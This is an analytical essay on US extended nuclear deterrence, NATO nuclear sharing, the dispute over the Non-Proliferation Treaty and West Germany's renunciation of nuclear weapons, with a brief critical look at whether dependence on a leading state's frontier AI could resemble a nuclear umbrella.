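# Nuclear Umbrellas and Allied Dependence: Accepted Subordination and the Prospect of an AI Umbrella

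## What a nuclear umbrella is and what its allies give up

A nuclear umbrella is the protection that a nuclear-armed state gives an ally by threatening to use its weapons if someone attacks that ally. Strategists call this extended nuclear deterrence because the threat covers more than the state's own territory. The United States has had this policy since the early 1950s, when Western Europe faced a much larger Soviet army. More than thirty states now rely on it. *Toward a New Strategic Approach to U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (Gasser, 2025) lists Japan, South Korea, Australia and the members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). Two NATO members, Britain and France, also have their own nuclear weapons.

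The Soviet Union once extended a similar umbrella to its allies in Eastern Europe, and *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* (Narang, 2014) treats the Warsaw Pact as the other famous case. Today the United States is the only state that officially extends its deterrent to others, according to *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (Rühle, 2026). Rühle, who spent three decades on NATO's staff, leaves out Russia's nuclear arrangement with Belarus because Belarus seems to have little say in it. His usage implies that an arrangement counts as an umbrella only if the ally has some say. That say is limited, since the decision to use American weapons belongs to the American president.

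The ally's largest concession in return is to forgo nuclear weapons of its own. This leaves the final decision on its survival to a foreign head of government. Gasser explains that the United States has always had two purposes: to keep enemies from attacking countries that matter to it, and to keep those countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there would be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. American officials also worried that an ally with its own weapons might start a war that the United States would not have chosen. The ally usually gives up some freedom to set its own policy as well. *High, Dry and Allied* (Rubin 2026) summarises an older strand of alliance research that describes the bargain between unequal allies in these terms, with the strong state supplying protection and the weak one ceding influence over its own choices.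 The United States gets bases, shared intelligence, arms sales and diplomatic support.

### What the treaties promise

No treaty obliges the United States to use nuclear weapons to defend an ally. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty declares an attack on one member an attack on all and commits each member to take "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force", so members must help but each decides what help is necessary. The US treaties with Australia (1951), South Korea (1953) and Japan (1960) are no stricter. They commit each party to "act to meet the common danger" in accordance with its own constitutional processes. None of these four treaties mentions nuclear weapons.

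The nuclear part of the promise rests on declarations by American leaders and officials, and on the forces behind those declarations. Rühle therefore thinks the common phrase "nuclear guarantee" is a mistake. In his view, Washington promises only not to rule out a nuclear response.

Declarations are easier to change than treaties, and recent American ones contain little about extended nuclear deterrence. The Cipher Brief's *The Nuclear Umbrella is Bent, Not Broken*, a 2026 defence of the policy, concedes that the National Security Strategy of 2025 does not mention it and that the National Defense Strategy of 2026 has no explicit reference to it. It also concedes that the second Trump administration has issued no Nuclear Posture Review, the document in which every administration since 1994 had set out what its nuclear weapons were for. Creedon (2026), in *Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, links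 the unease of allies in Europe and Asia to these documents and to remarks by senior officials. For now, the declared commitment rests heavily on a speech in February 2026, in which Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told NATO defence ministers, "We will continue to provide the U.S. extended nuclear deterrent."

### Would Washington risk New York?

When only the United States could destroy an enemy's cities, it could threaten to do so on behalf of Paris at little risk to itself. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, a president who used nuclear weapons to save an ally would expose those cities to destruction, so everyone had reason to wonder whether he would do it. Gasser quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, whose work shaped much of deterrence theory, as saying that threats to defend the homeland are credible even when unstated, while threats to defend places abroad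 "have to be made credible".

People usually put the question as whether Washington would trade New York for Paris, a phrase that Gasser traces to Charles de Gaulle's talks with Kennedy in Paris in 1961. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961) from that visit, de Gaulle argued that the United States would find the decision to use nuclear weapons extremely hard because each superpower could now destroy the other. He expected it to use them only if it felt its own territory was directly threatened. Kennedy answered that for the United States the defence of Europe and its own defence were the same thing. "Since you say so, Mr. President, I believe you," de Gaulle replied, but he then asked whether anyone could be certain, and at what moment the Americans would fire. He added that in Kennedy's place he would not know either.

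A president can sincerely intend to keep the promise and still not know what he or his successor would do when the time came, so de Gaulle's last remark did not accuse Kennedy of lying. Kennedy fairly replied that Germans could ask the same thing about a French bomb. The doubt applies to any promise to run a mortal risk for someone else.

Skeptics have since become bolder. In a 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press call the umbrella "broken" and argue that fighting a major nuclear war for distant allies in regional conflicts no longer makes sense for the United States, whoever is president. Rühle replies that they ask the wrong question, because deterrence never depended on a president being willing to sacrifice New York for Seoul. No president would make that trade, he argues, and none should, since a president's first duty is to his own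 country.

Deterrence depended on Soviet fear that a war might turn nuclear. Freedman (2025), in *Europe's Nuclear Deterrent*, describes this with Schelling's phrase, the "threat that leaves something to chance". Nobody could be sure that the United States would answer a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons, but a large war between nuclear powers might run out of anyone's control, and Moscow could not count on its staying conventional. Freedman therefore sees no contradiction in the Soviets having reason to fear an American response that the allies had reason to doubt.

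To use invented numbers, suppose an attacker values a piece of allied territory at 10 and would lose 1,000 if the protector replied with nuclear weapons. Let *p* be the attacker's estimate of the chance of such a reply. If the attacker would keep the territory either way, the attack is worth 10 − 1,000*p* to it. This is negative when *p* is above 0.01, so an estimate just over 1 per cent is enough to deter the attack.

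The ally's calculation is different. It cannot know what the attacker is thinking, so suppose it allows a one-in-ten chance that the attack comes anyway, through misjudgement or recklessness. If the attack comes, the ally loses 1,000 if the protector stands aside and nothing if the protector acts. Suppose the ally shares the attacker's estimate, *p*, of the chance that the protector will act. Its expected loss is then 0.1 × (1 − *p*) × 1,000, or 100(1 − *p*). At a *p* of 1.1 per cent, which would deter a calculating enemy, the ally still faces an expected loss of almost 99. If it will tolerate an expected loss of at most 5, it needs *p* to be at least 95 per cent.

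Those figures were chosen to match a famous remark by Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the late 1960s, which Gasser cites from Healey's 1989 memoir. Healey held that 5 per cent credibility of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that reassuring the Europeans took 95 per cent. The percentages are a quip rather than measurements, but the asymmetry they describe is real. An attacker weighs a small chance of catastrophe against a limited prize, while the ally already has everything at stake and is concerned with what happens if the attacker miscalculates.

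The invented example depends on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker values the territory at only 10. If the value is 500, the threshold rises from 1 per cent to 50, and some attackers do care that much. *Healey is Wrong* (Santoro and Glosserman 2016) quotes a Chinese strategist who says that territory in East Asia is vital to China, while America has only its credibility at stake there. The second assumption is that a protector who acts saves the ally. The same paper describes a discussion in which a Japanese participant was quite sure that Washington would retaliate after a North Korean attack, but said, "The problem is I won't care. I'll be dead."

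Santoro and Glosserman concluded in 2016 that Healey's remark was out of date. They wrote that allies trusted the United States and that the pressing job was to convince North Korea, China and Russia. Ten years later, allied doubt about American commitment is again the main subject of the literature. But the United States still has to convince its adversaries, because an ally's trust in its protector does not by itself deter an enemy.

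### Closing the gap

Most of the arrangements that make up extended deterrence exist to provide the reassurance that Healey thought so hard to provide. The oldest is stationing troops in allied countries. Kennedy told de Gaulle that American troops were in Europe so that a Soviet attack on the allies would be "physically and automatically an attack on the United States". The troops serve as a tripwire. They may be too few to win, but an invader would have to kill them, and a president would then find it very hard to stay out. A 1988 study by Paul Huth, which Gasser cites, supports this idea. It found that alliance ties did little for credibility unless the stronger state stationed forces on the weaker one's soil.

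The United States also moved nuclear weapons close to the likely battlefield. It began sending them to Europe in the mid-1950s and had more than 7,000 there by 1966. The number in South Korea reached about 1,000 in the 1960s. Creedon, who recounts this history, stresses that all of them stayed under American control, even those that allied aircraft were to deliver in war. The last weapons left South Korea in 1991, but about a hundred bombs remain in Europe.

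It is doubtful whether such deployments deter anyone. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser compared cases from 1950 to 2000 and found that a defence pact with a nuclear state discouraged attacks, but that basing the weapons on the ally's territory did not discourage them further. Freedman likewise judged that no choice of weapons could solve the credibility problem once the Soviets could retaliate after any first strike. In a letter to *The Times*, the Oxford historian Michael Howard (1981) attacked the plan to put new American missiles in Europe as a technical answer to the worries of a few specialists. He argued that American bases, people and economic links tied the United States to Europe, and that one missile more or less would change nothing.

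Allies still ask for deployments. When a commission of the US Congress consulted them for its 2023 report, they stressed how much they wanted American forces nearby. This may be reasonable. A bomb stored in Germany may reassure the German government even if it does nothing more to deter Russia, if only because removing it would take a visible decision.

Public statements are an easier way to reassure allies. President Obama declared the defence of Tallinn, Riga and Vilnius just as important as that of Berlin, Paris and London. There is some evidence that such statements work. Gasser reports a finding by Roseanne McManus that visible commitment from individual American leaders made attacks on their allies less likely. But a later leader can undermine that reassurance. Asked about Article 5 in February 2025, President Trump said that he supported it, and added that he did not expect to have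 "any reason for it".

Washington also holds regular talks with allies on nuclear matters, through NATO's Nuclear Planning Group and later arrangements in Asia. These talks give allies information and a chance to influence plans, but the final decision stays with Washington.

Narang studied defence pacts between 1950 and 2001 to find out whether a pact's design affects allies' confidence in their protector. Nobody can observe what a government privately believes, so he looked at behaviour. Non-nuclear partners spent less on defence and were less likely to pursue a bomb when a pact had more precise terms and more extensive military institutions. He takes both behaviours as signs of confidence. This is a correlation, and earlier studies had disagreed even on whether nuclear protection reduces proliferation. The lower spending may also reflect growing dependence, because an ally that spends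 less when it feels safe has fewer forces of its own after some decades. Narang's data cannot separate confidence from dependence, and the two may be the same thing.

### Abandonment and entrapment

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), the political scientist Glenn Snyder describes two fears that allies face. Abandonment, the fear discussed so far, is the fear that an ally will fail to honour its commitment. Entrapment is the fear of being drawn into a war that serves the ally's interests and not one's own. Snyder credits both terms to Michael Mandelbaum. The ally faces a dilemma because the two fears are connected.

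Rubin describes an inverse relationship between the risks of abandonment and entrapment. A government that fears abandonment naturally tries to be a better ally by backing the protector's policies, hosting its bases and sending troops to its wars. Each of these ties it more closely to conflicts it did not choose and makes its territory a more attractive target. If it instead fears entrapment, it keeps its distance, criticises the protector and refuses some bases and overflights, and the protector starts to doubt that the ally is worth the risk.

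De Gaulle voiced both fears in a single conversation. He doubted that the Americans would use their nuclear weapons to defend Europe. He also feared that they might use smaller battlefield weapons, in which case Soviet and American weapons would devastate Central and Western Europe while Russia and the United States remained untouched. Stationing weapons in Europe to reassure allies that the United States would defend them also made a nuclear war confined to Europe more plausible.

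Protectors face the dilemma too, since a firm promise may embolden a reckless ally and a weak one may lose a useful ally. Snyder observes that a vague commitment gives a state bargaining power over its ally, although a firm and explicit one works better against an enemy. The loose wording of the treaties therefore gives every ally a reason to stay in favour, as well as protecting the American constitution. The dependence was also unequal, because the European members of NATO relied on the United States directly for their defence, while the United States relied on them only indirectly, through its interest in containing Soviet power.

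Snyder thought that the Cold War softened the dilemma. With only two great powers, the Europeans had no other protector to turn to, and Washington's own interests kept it from letting Western Europe fall, whatever the treaty said. If that is right, the case that Lind and Press make in 2026 is more serious than the old complaint that Washington would not risk New York to save Paris. As The Cipher Brief summarises it, they hold that Russia and North Korea now pose regional threats, with no global balance of power at stake. Allies would then have to rely on the American promise without the self-interest that once backed it.

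### A kind master and no master

Relying on a stronger friend is ordinary in politics, but it raises a question of freedom if the friend is also a master. The philosopher Philip Pettit, a leading modern theorist of republicanism, defines domination as being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used. His standard example is a slave with a kind master, who may go years without being beaten or given an order. Pettit argues that the slave is still unfree because his good treatment depends on the master's goodwill, and that he will have learned to watch the master's moods and flatter him. A person with no master is free of this domination, even if his life is harder.

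Applied to alliances, this distinction means that seventy years of considerate American behaviour would not show that the allies are free of domination, since even a kind master dominates. But the protector's power does not by itself show that they are dominated. It is mainly a power to withhold help, and a neighbour who may refuse to lend his ladder is nobody's master. The case looks different if an ally gave up its own nuclear option at the protector's request and now takes the protector's instructions on other matters.

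Some writers on artificial intelligence treat the nuclear umbrella as a precedent. If one state gains a long lead in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, other states may be unable to defend themselves or run their economies without its help. These writers argue that such dependence could be acceptable, because dozens of countries, many of them rich democracies, already depend for their survival on weapons that a foreign president controls. These countries do not live as subject peoples, and they accept the arrangement and object mainly when it seems about to end. Under a comparable AI umbrella, the leading state would protect its allies with its AI or assure them access to it, and would keep final control.

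The argument is worth considering because its factual premise is largely true. Allied governments value the umbrella and work to keep it, as Rühle points out. But he also calls every alternative weak, and Gasser finds none that allies regard as credible. People accept their only option for many reasons, so their acceptance is little evidence that the terms are good. The inference also holds only if dependence on an AI umbrella would share the features that made nuclear dependence bearable, which requires knowing what those features were.

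Allies under the same umbrella have fared quite differently, and five questions help to compare them. First, who makes the final decision to use nuclear weapons? The president always decides for American weapons, but an ally with its own arsenal can decide for itself whether to use it. Second, what say does the ally have before that decision, and does its input ever change a plan? Third, what can the protector withdraw, and how fast? A president can retract a declaration in an afternoon, while bringing brigades and their families home takes months. Fourth, what does the protector ask for in return, in money, bases, votes or silence? Fifth, what would the ally lose by leaving? A country with nuclear latency, meaning it could build a bomb fairly quickly but hasn't, can consider leaving in a way that a country without reactors or engineers cannot, and its protector knows this when they negotiate.

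## NATO: American bombs on European bases

In a war, the air forces of four allies would fly some of the American nuclear bombs in Europe to their targets. NATO calls this nuclear sharing. During the Cold War the United States also kept nuclear weapons in South Korea and the Philippines, but Creedon points out that no ally there had a part in delivering them. Nuclear sharing therefore gives a fair idea of how much control an ally can get over another country's weapons.

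### The bombs and their guards

The weapon is the B61, an unpowered bomb dropped from aircraft. By January 2025 the United States had replaced the older versions in Europe with the B61-12. Its new tail steers it, making it more accurate. A more accurate bomb can destroy its target with a smaller explosion and less fallout (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026).

Governments do not publish the number of bombs. NATO acknowledges only "a limited number" at "certain locations". *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed estimates, based largely on satellite images and official documents.

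| Base | Estimated bombs | Aircraft that would carry them |
|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel, Belgium | 10–15 | Belgian F-16s, with F-35As due from 2027 |
| Volkel, Netherlands | 10–15 | Dutch F-35As, since June 2024 |
| Büchel, Germany | 10–15 | German Tornados, with F-35As due from 2027 |
| Ghedi, Italy | 10–15 | Italian Tornados, with F-35As to follow |
| Aviano, Italy | 20–30 | American F-16s |
| Incirlik, Turkey | 20–30 | American aircraft, which would have to fly in |

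The rows add up to between 80 and 120. In 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington, put the total at 100 to 120, while *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) gives about 100 for February of that year. Their agreement is weak confirmation, because the same small team at the federation produces all of these estimates.

Half of the bombs in the table are for American crews. Turkey does not let the United States base fighter-bombers permanently at Incirlik, so in a crisis American aircraft would have to collect the bombs stored there, or the United States would have to ship them elsewhere before they could be used. Turkish and Greek pilots have only a reserve role, and the bombs once kept in Greece are gone.

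Britain may be a sixth host. On 17 July 2025 analysts tracked an American nuclear transport plane from Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico. The Federation of American Scientists considers the flight alongside years of evidence that the Americans were preparing the base at Lakenheath, in eastern England, for B61s. But the building work there was unfinished, and Kristensen and colleagues treat the presence of bombs as uncertain. Some press reports already list Britain as a host without qualification. If bombs have arrived, they have returned to a base that held 110 in the early 2000s, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK Seeks to Boost Nuclear Capability*.

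The host country provides the site and much of the security around it, but American forces keep custody of the bombs. At a typical base, the bombs are stored in vaults under the floors of eleven aircraft shelters. Each vault works like a lift and can hold four bombs, though it is thought to normally hold one or two. At bases where allied aircraft would carry the bombs, a US Air Force unit called a munitions support squadron controls and maintains them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Europe* (2021) notes that NATO calls itself a nuclear alliance but owns no nuclear weapons.

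Each bomb also contains an electronic lock, known as a permissive action link, that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code, which is sent through the American chain of command. A host government that overpowered the American guards would therefore have a bomb it could not set off as designed. A state with good engineers might eventually bypass the lock or reuse the nuclear material, but probably not in time for the crisis that had led it to seize the bomb.

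### From request to release

Suppose Russian troops have invaded one of the Baltic states, and NATO's supreme commander in Europe, who has always been an American officer, asks for a nuclear strike by allied aircraft. According to a NATO factsheet of February 2022, the mission needs explicit political approval from the Nuclear Planning Group, in which the allies' defence ministers sit, and authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. NATO does not explain why the prime minister must authorise the use of American bombs, but the reason is probably that Britain commits its own nuclear submarines to the alliance.

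The president's order then travels down the American chain of command to the squadron at the base. The Americans bring the bomb up from its vault and unlock it, and it is loaded onto the allied aircraft. The pilot flies on the orders of his own government, while other allies send conventional aircraft in support.

An ally can stop this process at two points. Its minister can object in the Nuclear Planning Group, where decisions need consensus, and its government can refuse to send its own pilots and aircraft. Van Hooft (2026), in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, observes that needing permission from both the American president and European leaders makes the weapons less likely to be used.

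The ally can only refuse, though. It cannot order a strike or unlock a bomb that the president wants to leave in the vault. Its veto therefore gives it some protection against entrapment but none against abandonment.

The host countries' veto covers very little of the American arsenal. The United States had about 1,770 warheads deployed in February 2026, of which roughly 1,370 were on ballistic missiles and 300 at bomber bases at home. The hundred or so in Europe were less than 6 per cent of the total, and those meant for allied aircraft were about 3 per cent. If Belgium refused to take part in a strike, the president could order a submarine to carry it out instead. No host has a veto over the strategic forces of NATO's nuclear members, "particularly those of the United States", which NATO describes as the supreme guarantee of the alliance's security.

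### Time and circumstances permitting

In May 1962, at a meeting in Athens, NATO's nuclear powers promised to consult the other members before using nuclear weapons, "time and circumstances permitting". The qualification was reasonable, because Soviet missiles could have reached Western Europe in minutes, too quickly for fifteen governments to hold a useful discussion. But the American president would decide whether there was time. The Athens guidelines therefore gave the allies a right to consultation that he could set aside in exactly the emergency for which they wanted it, although he would have had less excuse to do so in a slow conventional war.

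The United States also made a less well-known promise that year not to change its battlefield nuclear forces in Europe unilaterally. Frühling and O'Neil (2017), in *Nuclear weapons, the United States and alliances in Europe and Asia*, call this a cornerstone of NATO's nuclear consensus, because it gives the allies a say in deployments that the United States would otherwise decide alone. They argue that the United States could not easily punish the Turkish government by withdrawing the bombs based in Turkey, since this would also unsettle American relations with every other member.

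That makes the bombs harder to withdraw than a presidential declaration, but they aren't permanent. Incirlik had 90 in 2000 and has 20 to 30 now, and the United States removed all its bombs from Greece and the earlier stock from Lakenheath. Creedon recalls that in 2010 Secretary of State Hillary Clinton offered to remove the weapons from Europe in exchange for further cuts in Russia's arsenal. The allies had won a say in such decisions, and several of them would have welcomed the bombs' removal at the time.

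A right to consultation is also of little use to a government that knows nothing about the plans. The Nuclear Planning Group, which NATO set up in 1966, addressed that problem. According to NATO, it let the non-nuclear allies shape nuclear policy so that their security would be guaranteed without their acquiring nuclear weapons. The group followed the failure of the Multilateral Force, a more ambitious scheme in which several allies would have jointly crewed a nuclear-armed fleet.

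Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, wanted the group for his own reasons. He was trying to move NATO from early and massive nuclear retaliation to flexible response, a strategy that would rely more on conventional forces at first, and he needed the Europeans to change their defence plans. He could not simply threaten to take the American warheads away, because NATO had built its existing defence around them and would have become weaker just when he wanted it stronger. So he shared American thinking with the allies, hoping to persuade them.

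Frühling and O'Neil find that the United States and its allies persuaded each other, and that the resulting strategy was a compromise. The allies accepted a smaller role for battlefield nuclear weapons, but they also challenged American claims that NATO could hold off a Soviet attack with conventional forces alone.

At first the group had four permanent members, the United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany, and three seats that rotated among the rest. NATO abolished the rotation in 1979 and gave every member a place, according to *Strategic shift* (2026) from the defence news site Warsight. Today France is the only member outside the group. The United States permanently chairs the High Level Group, the body of senior officials that advises the ministers.

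West Germany provides the best evidence that a non-nuclear member could change a plan. It was the likely battlefield, so its officials cared about which weapons NATO would use and where. By 1973 they had got NATO to agree not to explode nuclear weapons at ground level on allied territory, since ground-level explosions cause the worst fallout, or use any there larger than ten kilotons, somewhat less than the Hiroshima bomb. They also argued that if NATO fired nuclear weapons at all, it should fire them early and at targets beyond Germany. In 1987, after two decades of such bargaining, NATO adopted general guidelines for using nuclear weapons.

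The group was much less help in answering de Gaulle's question to Kennedy, which was whether the president would act. Its members could study plans, ranges and yields, but they could not learn from these whether a president would be willing to carry out a plan. In 1970, four years after the group began its work, Richard Nixon told his National Security Council, with no allied minister present, that the nuclear umbrella in NATO was "a lot of crap" and that the United States would never use its tactical nuclear weapons. He might have felt differently in a war.

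### Other reasons to take part

Allies have given up a lot for nuclear sharing, even though it covers few weapons and leaves the decision to use them with Washington. According to Frühling and O'Neil, deterrence is only one of the allies' aims, and often not the main one. They describe nuclear cooperation as a way for allies to bargain over the alliance's wider strategy and their own standing in it.

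Italy cared about its rank among the allies. In January 1979 the leaders of the United States, Britain, France and West Germany met in Guadeloupe and discussed new missiles for Europe without inviting Italy. Italy then volunteered to host some of the missiles, which made Italy harder to exclude. Its governments also valued nuclear sharing because it tied the country into NATO while the Communist Party was winning a large share of the vote.

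In the same episode, West Germany wanted Washington to take account of European interests. In a 1977 speech in London, the chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, complained that the Americans were negotiating limits on long-range weapons with Moscow while ignoring the Soviet advantage in Europe. Historians usually credit the speech with starting the missile affair, though Schmidt did not ask for any missiles. When Washington offered some in response, the Germans surprised the Americans by refusing to operate them or to be the only country to host them. They accepted the missiles once Belgium, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands had agreed to take some too.

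Norway got what it wanted without hosting American bombs. To reassure the Soviet Union, it allowed no nuclear weapons or permanent foreign bases on its soil in peacetime and kept nuclear-capable American aircraft out of exercises there. Yet its officials assumed throughout the Cold War that allied troops coming to help in wartime would bring nuclear weapons. Norway could maintain these restrictions because other countries hosted the bombs.

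These examples are persuasive evidence of how governments behaved, but they do not separate the motives as cleanly as Frühling and O'Neil suggest. Schmidt wanted influence over American policy because he feared that the Soviet Union would otherwise be able to dominate Western Europe, so he was worried about deterrence as well as standing.

Their other claim, which matters more for judging dependence, is that an ally's influence in nuclear matters has depended on its bargaining power rather than the size of the threat it faced. West Germany and South Korea were both on the front line of the Cold War, but only West Germany gained real influence over nuclear plans, because the United States could not do without its army and economy. Norway was weaker, but its location gave it bargaining power because the United States relied on it to track Soviet submarines. If this is right, the allies did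 not owe their influence to American generosity, and an ally with little to offer should not expect the same treatment.

Countries that host American bombs pay for the bases, commit aircraft and guards that could do other work, accept criticism from other states, and become targets. The German defence ministry recently asked for another €644 million for building work at Büchel, which would bring the total to about €1.95 billion for a base with 10 to 15 American bombs. That excludes the aircraft. Every host except Turkey is buying the American F-35A for the nuclear role, so an ally that wants to stay in the mission also becomes a long-term customer for American aircraft.

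A country that left nuclear sharing and sent its American bombs home would lose influence and annoy its allies, particularly those further east, but it would still be under the umbrella. Greece no longer hosts any bombs, yet it is still a member of NATO and has the same claim to its protection as Germany, which does host them.

### The dispute over the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states. Article I forbids them to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, directly or indirectly, and Article II forbids the other parties to receive them. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey belong to the treaty as non-nuclear states, and Russia and China accuse NATO of breaking it.

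Their case, as van Hooft explains it, depends on what would happen in a war. Once the Americans released the bombs to allied aircraft, several officially non-nuclear states would have nuclear weapons under their operational control. The worry is older than the treaty, and Russia was not the first to have it. Creedon recalls that in the 1950s some members of the US Congress thought that loading American bombs onto allied aircraft would mean losing control of them.

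NATO replies that the bombs remain in American custody and that the allies share a mission and the political responsibility for it, not the weapons. It adds that nuclear sharing already existed when the treaty negotiations began, and that the Soviet Union knew about it. According to NATO, American and Soviet diplomats worded the treaty so that it would not prohibit the arrangement, because both governments thought sharing would help keep Europeans, especially West Germans, from building their own bombs.

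The reply is convincing for peacetime, because nobody has transferred anything while the bombs sit in American vaults behind American codes. For wartime it needs a further argument, which American officials made when the Senate considered the treaty in 1968. They said that no transfer would take place unless there was a decision to go to war, and that the treaty would then no longer be controlling. This reading is possible, but it means that the ban on transfers lapses when a transfer would matter most. The appeal to history also has more force against Moscow, which took part in the drafting, than against the many countries that signed the treaty without doing so.

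Russia has since weakened its own objection to NATO's nuclear sharing. It has supplied Belarus with missile launchers and prepared it to carry Russian nuclear bombs on its aircraft. Kristensen and colleagues describe the arrangement as apparently similar to NATO's, with Russia keeping control of the warheads, but they found no clear evidence by late 2025 that any warheads had arrived. Van Hooft calls the Russian and Chinese objections self-serving and argues that sharing did a great deal to make the treaty possible. Even if he is right on both points, that does not settle whether a Belgian pilot carrying an American bomb would breach Article II.

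### New hosts and old doubts

For about twenty years after the Cold War, NATO's nuclear arrangements seemed likely to end. By about 2010 several members were openly asking why the bombs were still there. Many people in host countries had long wanted them removed, partly because they made the bases targets. Van Hooft judges that this opposition largely disappeared after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. He gives no survey figures, and Frühling and O'Neil noted in 2017 that many allied populations were more sceptical of nuclear weapons than their governments were. His judgement fits what governments have done since 2022, but voters' support may be less settled.

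Demand for American bombs has grown alongside doubts about America. In 2025 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, were among those who asked whether Europe could still rely on the American deterrent, a question the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 12/11/2025* (2025) calls long-suppressed. Van Hooft lists what followed in early 2026. The Trump administration declared that it would acquire Greenland, which belongs to a NATO ally. It went to war with Iran alongside Israel without notifying its allies, then scolded them for not sending ships and threatened to leave NATO. In its defence strategy, it ranked Europe third, behind the Western Hemisphere and the Indo-Pacific, and expected Europeans to provide most of their own conventional defence.

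Britain had already announced in June 2025 that it would buy at least 12 F-35As and rejoin the sharing mission, which would give the Royal Air Force a nuclear role for the first time since 1998. The aircraft will fly from Marham in Norfolk, where 24 disused vaults remain from the 1990s. Kristensen and Korda expect the role to begin in the early 2030s, although they had earlier thought the mid-2030s more likely. Britain has its own warheads on its submarines, but the bombs for these aircraft would presumably be American and under American control, so Britain could not use them alone.

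Poland has asked to join NATO's nuclear sharing more openly than any other country. Its former president Andrzej Duda invited the United States to station nuclear weapons there, and although the present government has been more cautious, the idea still has support in Warsaw. Poland's interest is partly about status. In 1997 NATO told Russia that it had no plans to put nuclear weapons in the new member states, and Frühling and O'Neil found that Poles resented this as second-class membership. Finland and Sweden, which joined NATO in 2023 and 2024, have indicated that they might accept American nuclear weapons in wartime.

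In June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that American officials were discussing with NATO colleagues whether to send nuclear-capable aircraft to more countries. *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says* (Höller, 2026) relays that Poland and the Baltic states were the keenest, that the talks were meant to calm European fears of being left alone, and that no agreement was close. In 2015, by contrast, many of the officials whom Frühling and O'Neil interviewed in the three Baltic capitals preferred to leave the nuclear arrangements as they were, because they thought a debate would distract NATO from the conventional forces they needed more urgently.

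By the end of July 2026, NATO was working on plans to build up its nuclear deterrent after years in which the number of weapons in Europe had only fallen, Haase (2026) reported in *Nato arbeitet an Plänen für Ausbau der atomaren Abschreckung*. n-tv's *Rutte* (2026) reported similar statements by the secretary general, Mark Rutte. As recently as 2021, his predecessor, Jens Stoltenberg, had said there were no plans to station nuclear weapons in any additional country.

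More allies have taken on supporting roles, which require no bombs on their soil. NATO rehearses the nuclear mission every autumn in an exercise called Steadfast Noon. The exercise involved 13 countries in 2024 and 14 in 2025, when Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden all sent conventional fighters for the first time. NATO (2026) announced that the next exercise would begin on 13 October 2026. *NATO presses ahead with 'Steadfast Noon' nuclear drill after Russia's nuclear warning* (Cook, 2026) reported that Italy would host it and 17 countries would join.

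None of this would give an ally the final decision. If Poland became a host and flew its own nuclear-capable aircraft, it would gain a veto over its own pilots, a closer view of the planning and an American unit on its territory, but the American president would still hold the codes. The bombs' military value is also unclear. Van Hooft notes that aircraft carrying them would have to get through dense Russian air defences, although the F-35 is harder to detect than the aircraft it replaces.

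Some proposals would go further and give Europeans their own deterrent to extend to one another. France already offers partners a role in its exercises and may temporarily send nuclear-capable aircraft to their bases, and Poland has signed up. Ford (2026), in *A New Force Posture Concept for Europeanizing Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks the French plan cannot replace the American umbrella, because France has not committed to fighting a nuclear war for others and rejects the idea of a limited nuclear response. But he believes Europe could build a suitable force more quickly and cheaply than most people assume. He also asks why anyone should believe France would risk Paris to protect Tallinn or Warsaw, just as de Gaulle asked whether America would risk New York to protect Paris. Estonia and Poland would face that question under any arrangement that left the decision to another country's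 president.

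## West Germany: giving up the nuclear option under pressure

Like Estonia and Poland today, West Germany during the Cold War was next to its likely enemy and depended on an American president for nuclear protection. Unlike them, it had the money and engineers to build its own bomb. It gave up that option in stages between 1954 and 1975. American officials pressed it to do so, but historians still disagree about how much their pressure achieved.

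### The pledge of 1954

By 1954 the Western allies wanted a West German army to help hold off the Soviet one, though the war against Hitler had ended only nine years earlier. They let West Germany rearm and join NATO on condition that its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, renounce nuclear weapons. But his pledge covered only production on West German soil (Schrafstetter 2024, *The Long Shadow of the Past*). The government in Bonn could still acquire nuclear weapons from someone else or help to build them in another country.

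Adenauer also treated the pledge as conditional. When Kennedy asked him years later whether he stood by it, he said he did, as long as "circumstances remain unchanged". He added that John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, had agreed to this reading. Lanoszka reports in *Atomic Assurance* (2018) that American officials looked into this claim in 1962 and could not confirm it.

Adenauer relied on American power but doubted that he could count on it for long. Henke writes in *Germany's new old nuclear dilemma* that Adenauer called it an "awful" problem that Germany depended on the judgment of one foreign leader. He also had to worry that the American president might use nuclear weapons too readily. A 1955 NATO exercise simulated a nuclear war over the alliance's territory, with more than five million West German casualties.

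In July 1956 the *New York Times* reported that Admiral Arthur Radford, the highest-ranking American officer, wanted to cut the US Army by a third. Adenauer wrote to Dulles that Europe was losing confidence in the United States, and that autumn he predicted in another letter that American troops would leave Germany within four years at most. He was wrong, but he had some reason to worry. *Stuck Onshore* (2024) describes the Eisenhower administration as determined to reduce its role in Europe, and says Eisenhower complained of having "a greater position of responsibility than was necessary". He kept American divisions in Europe in 1956 partly because he thought removing them would damage Adenauer too much.

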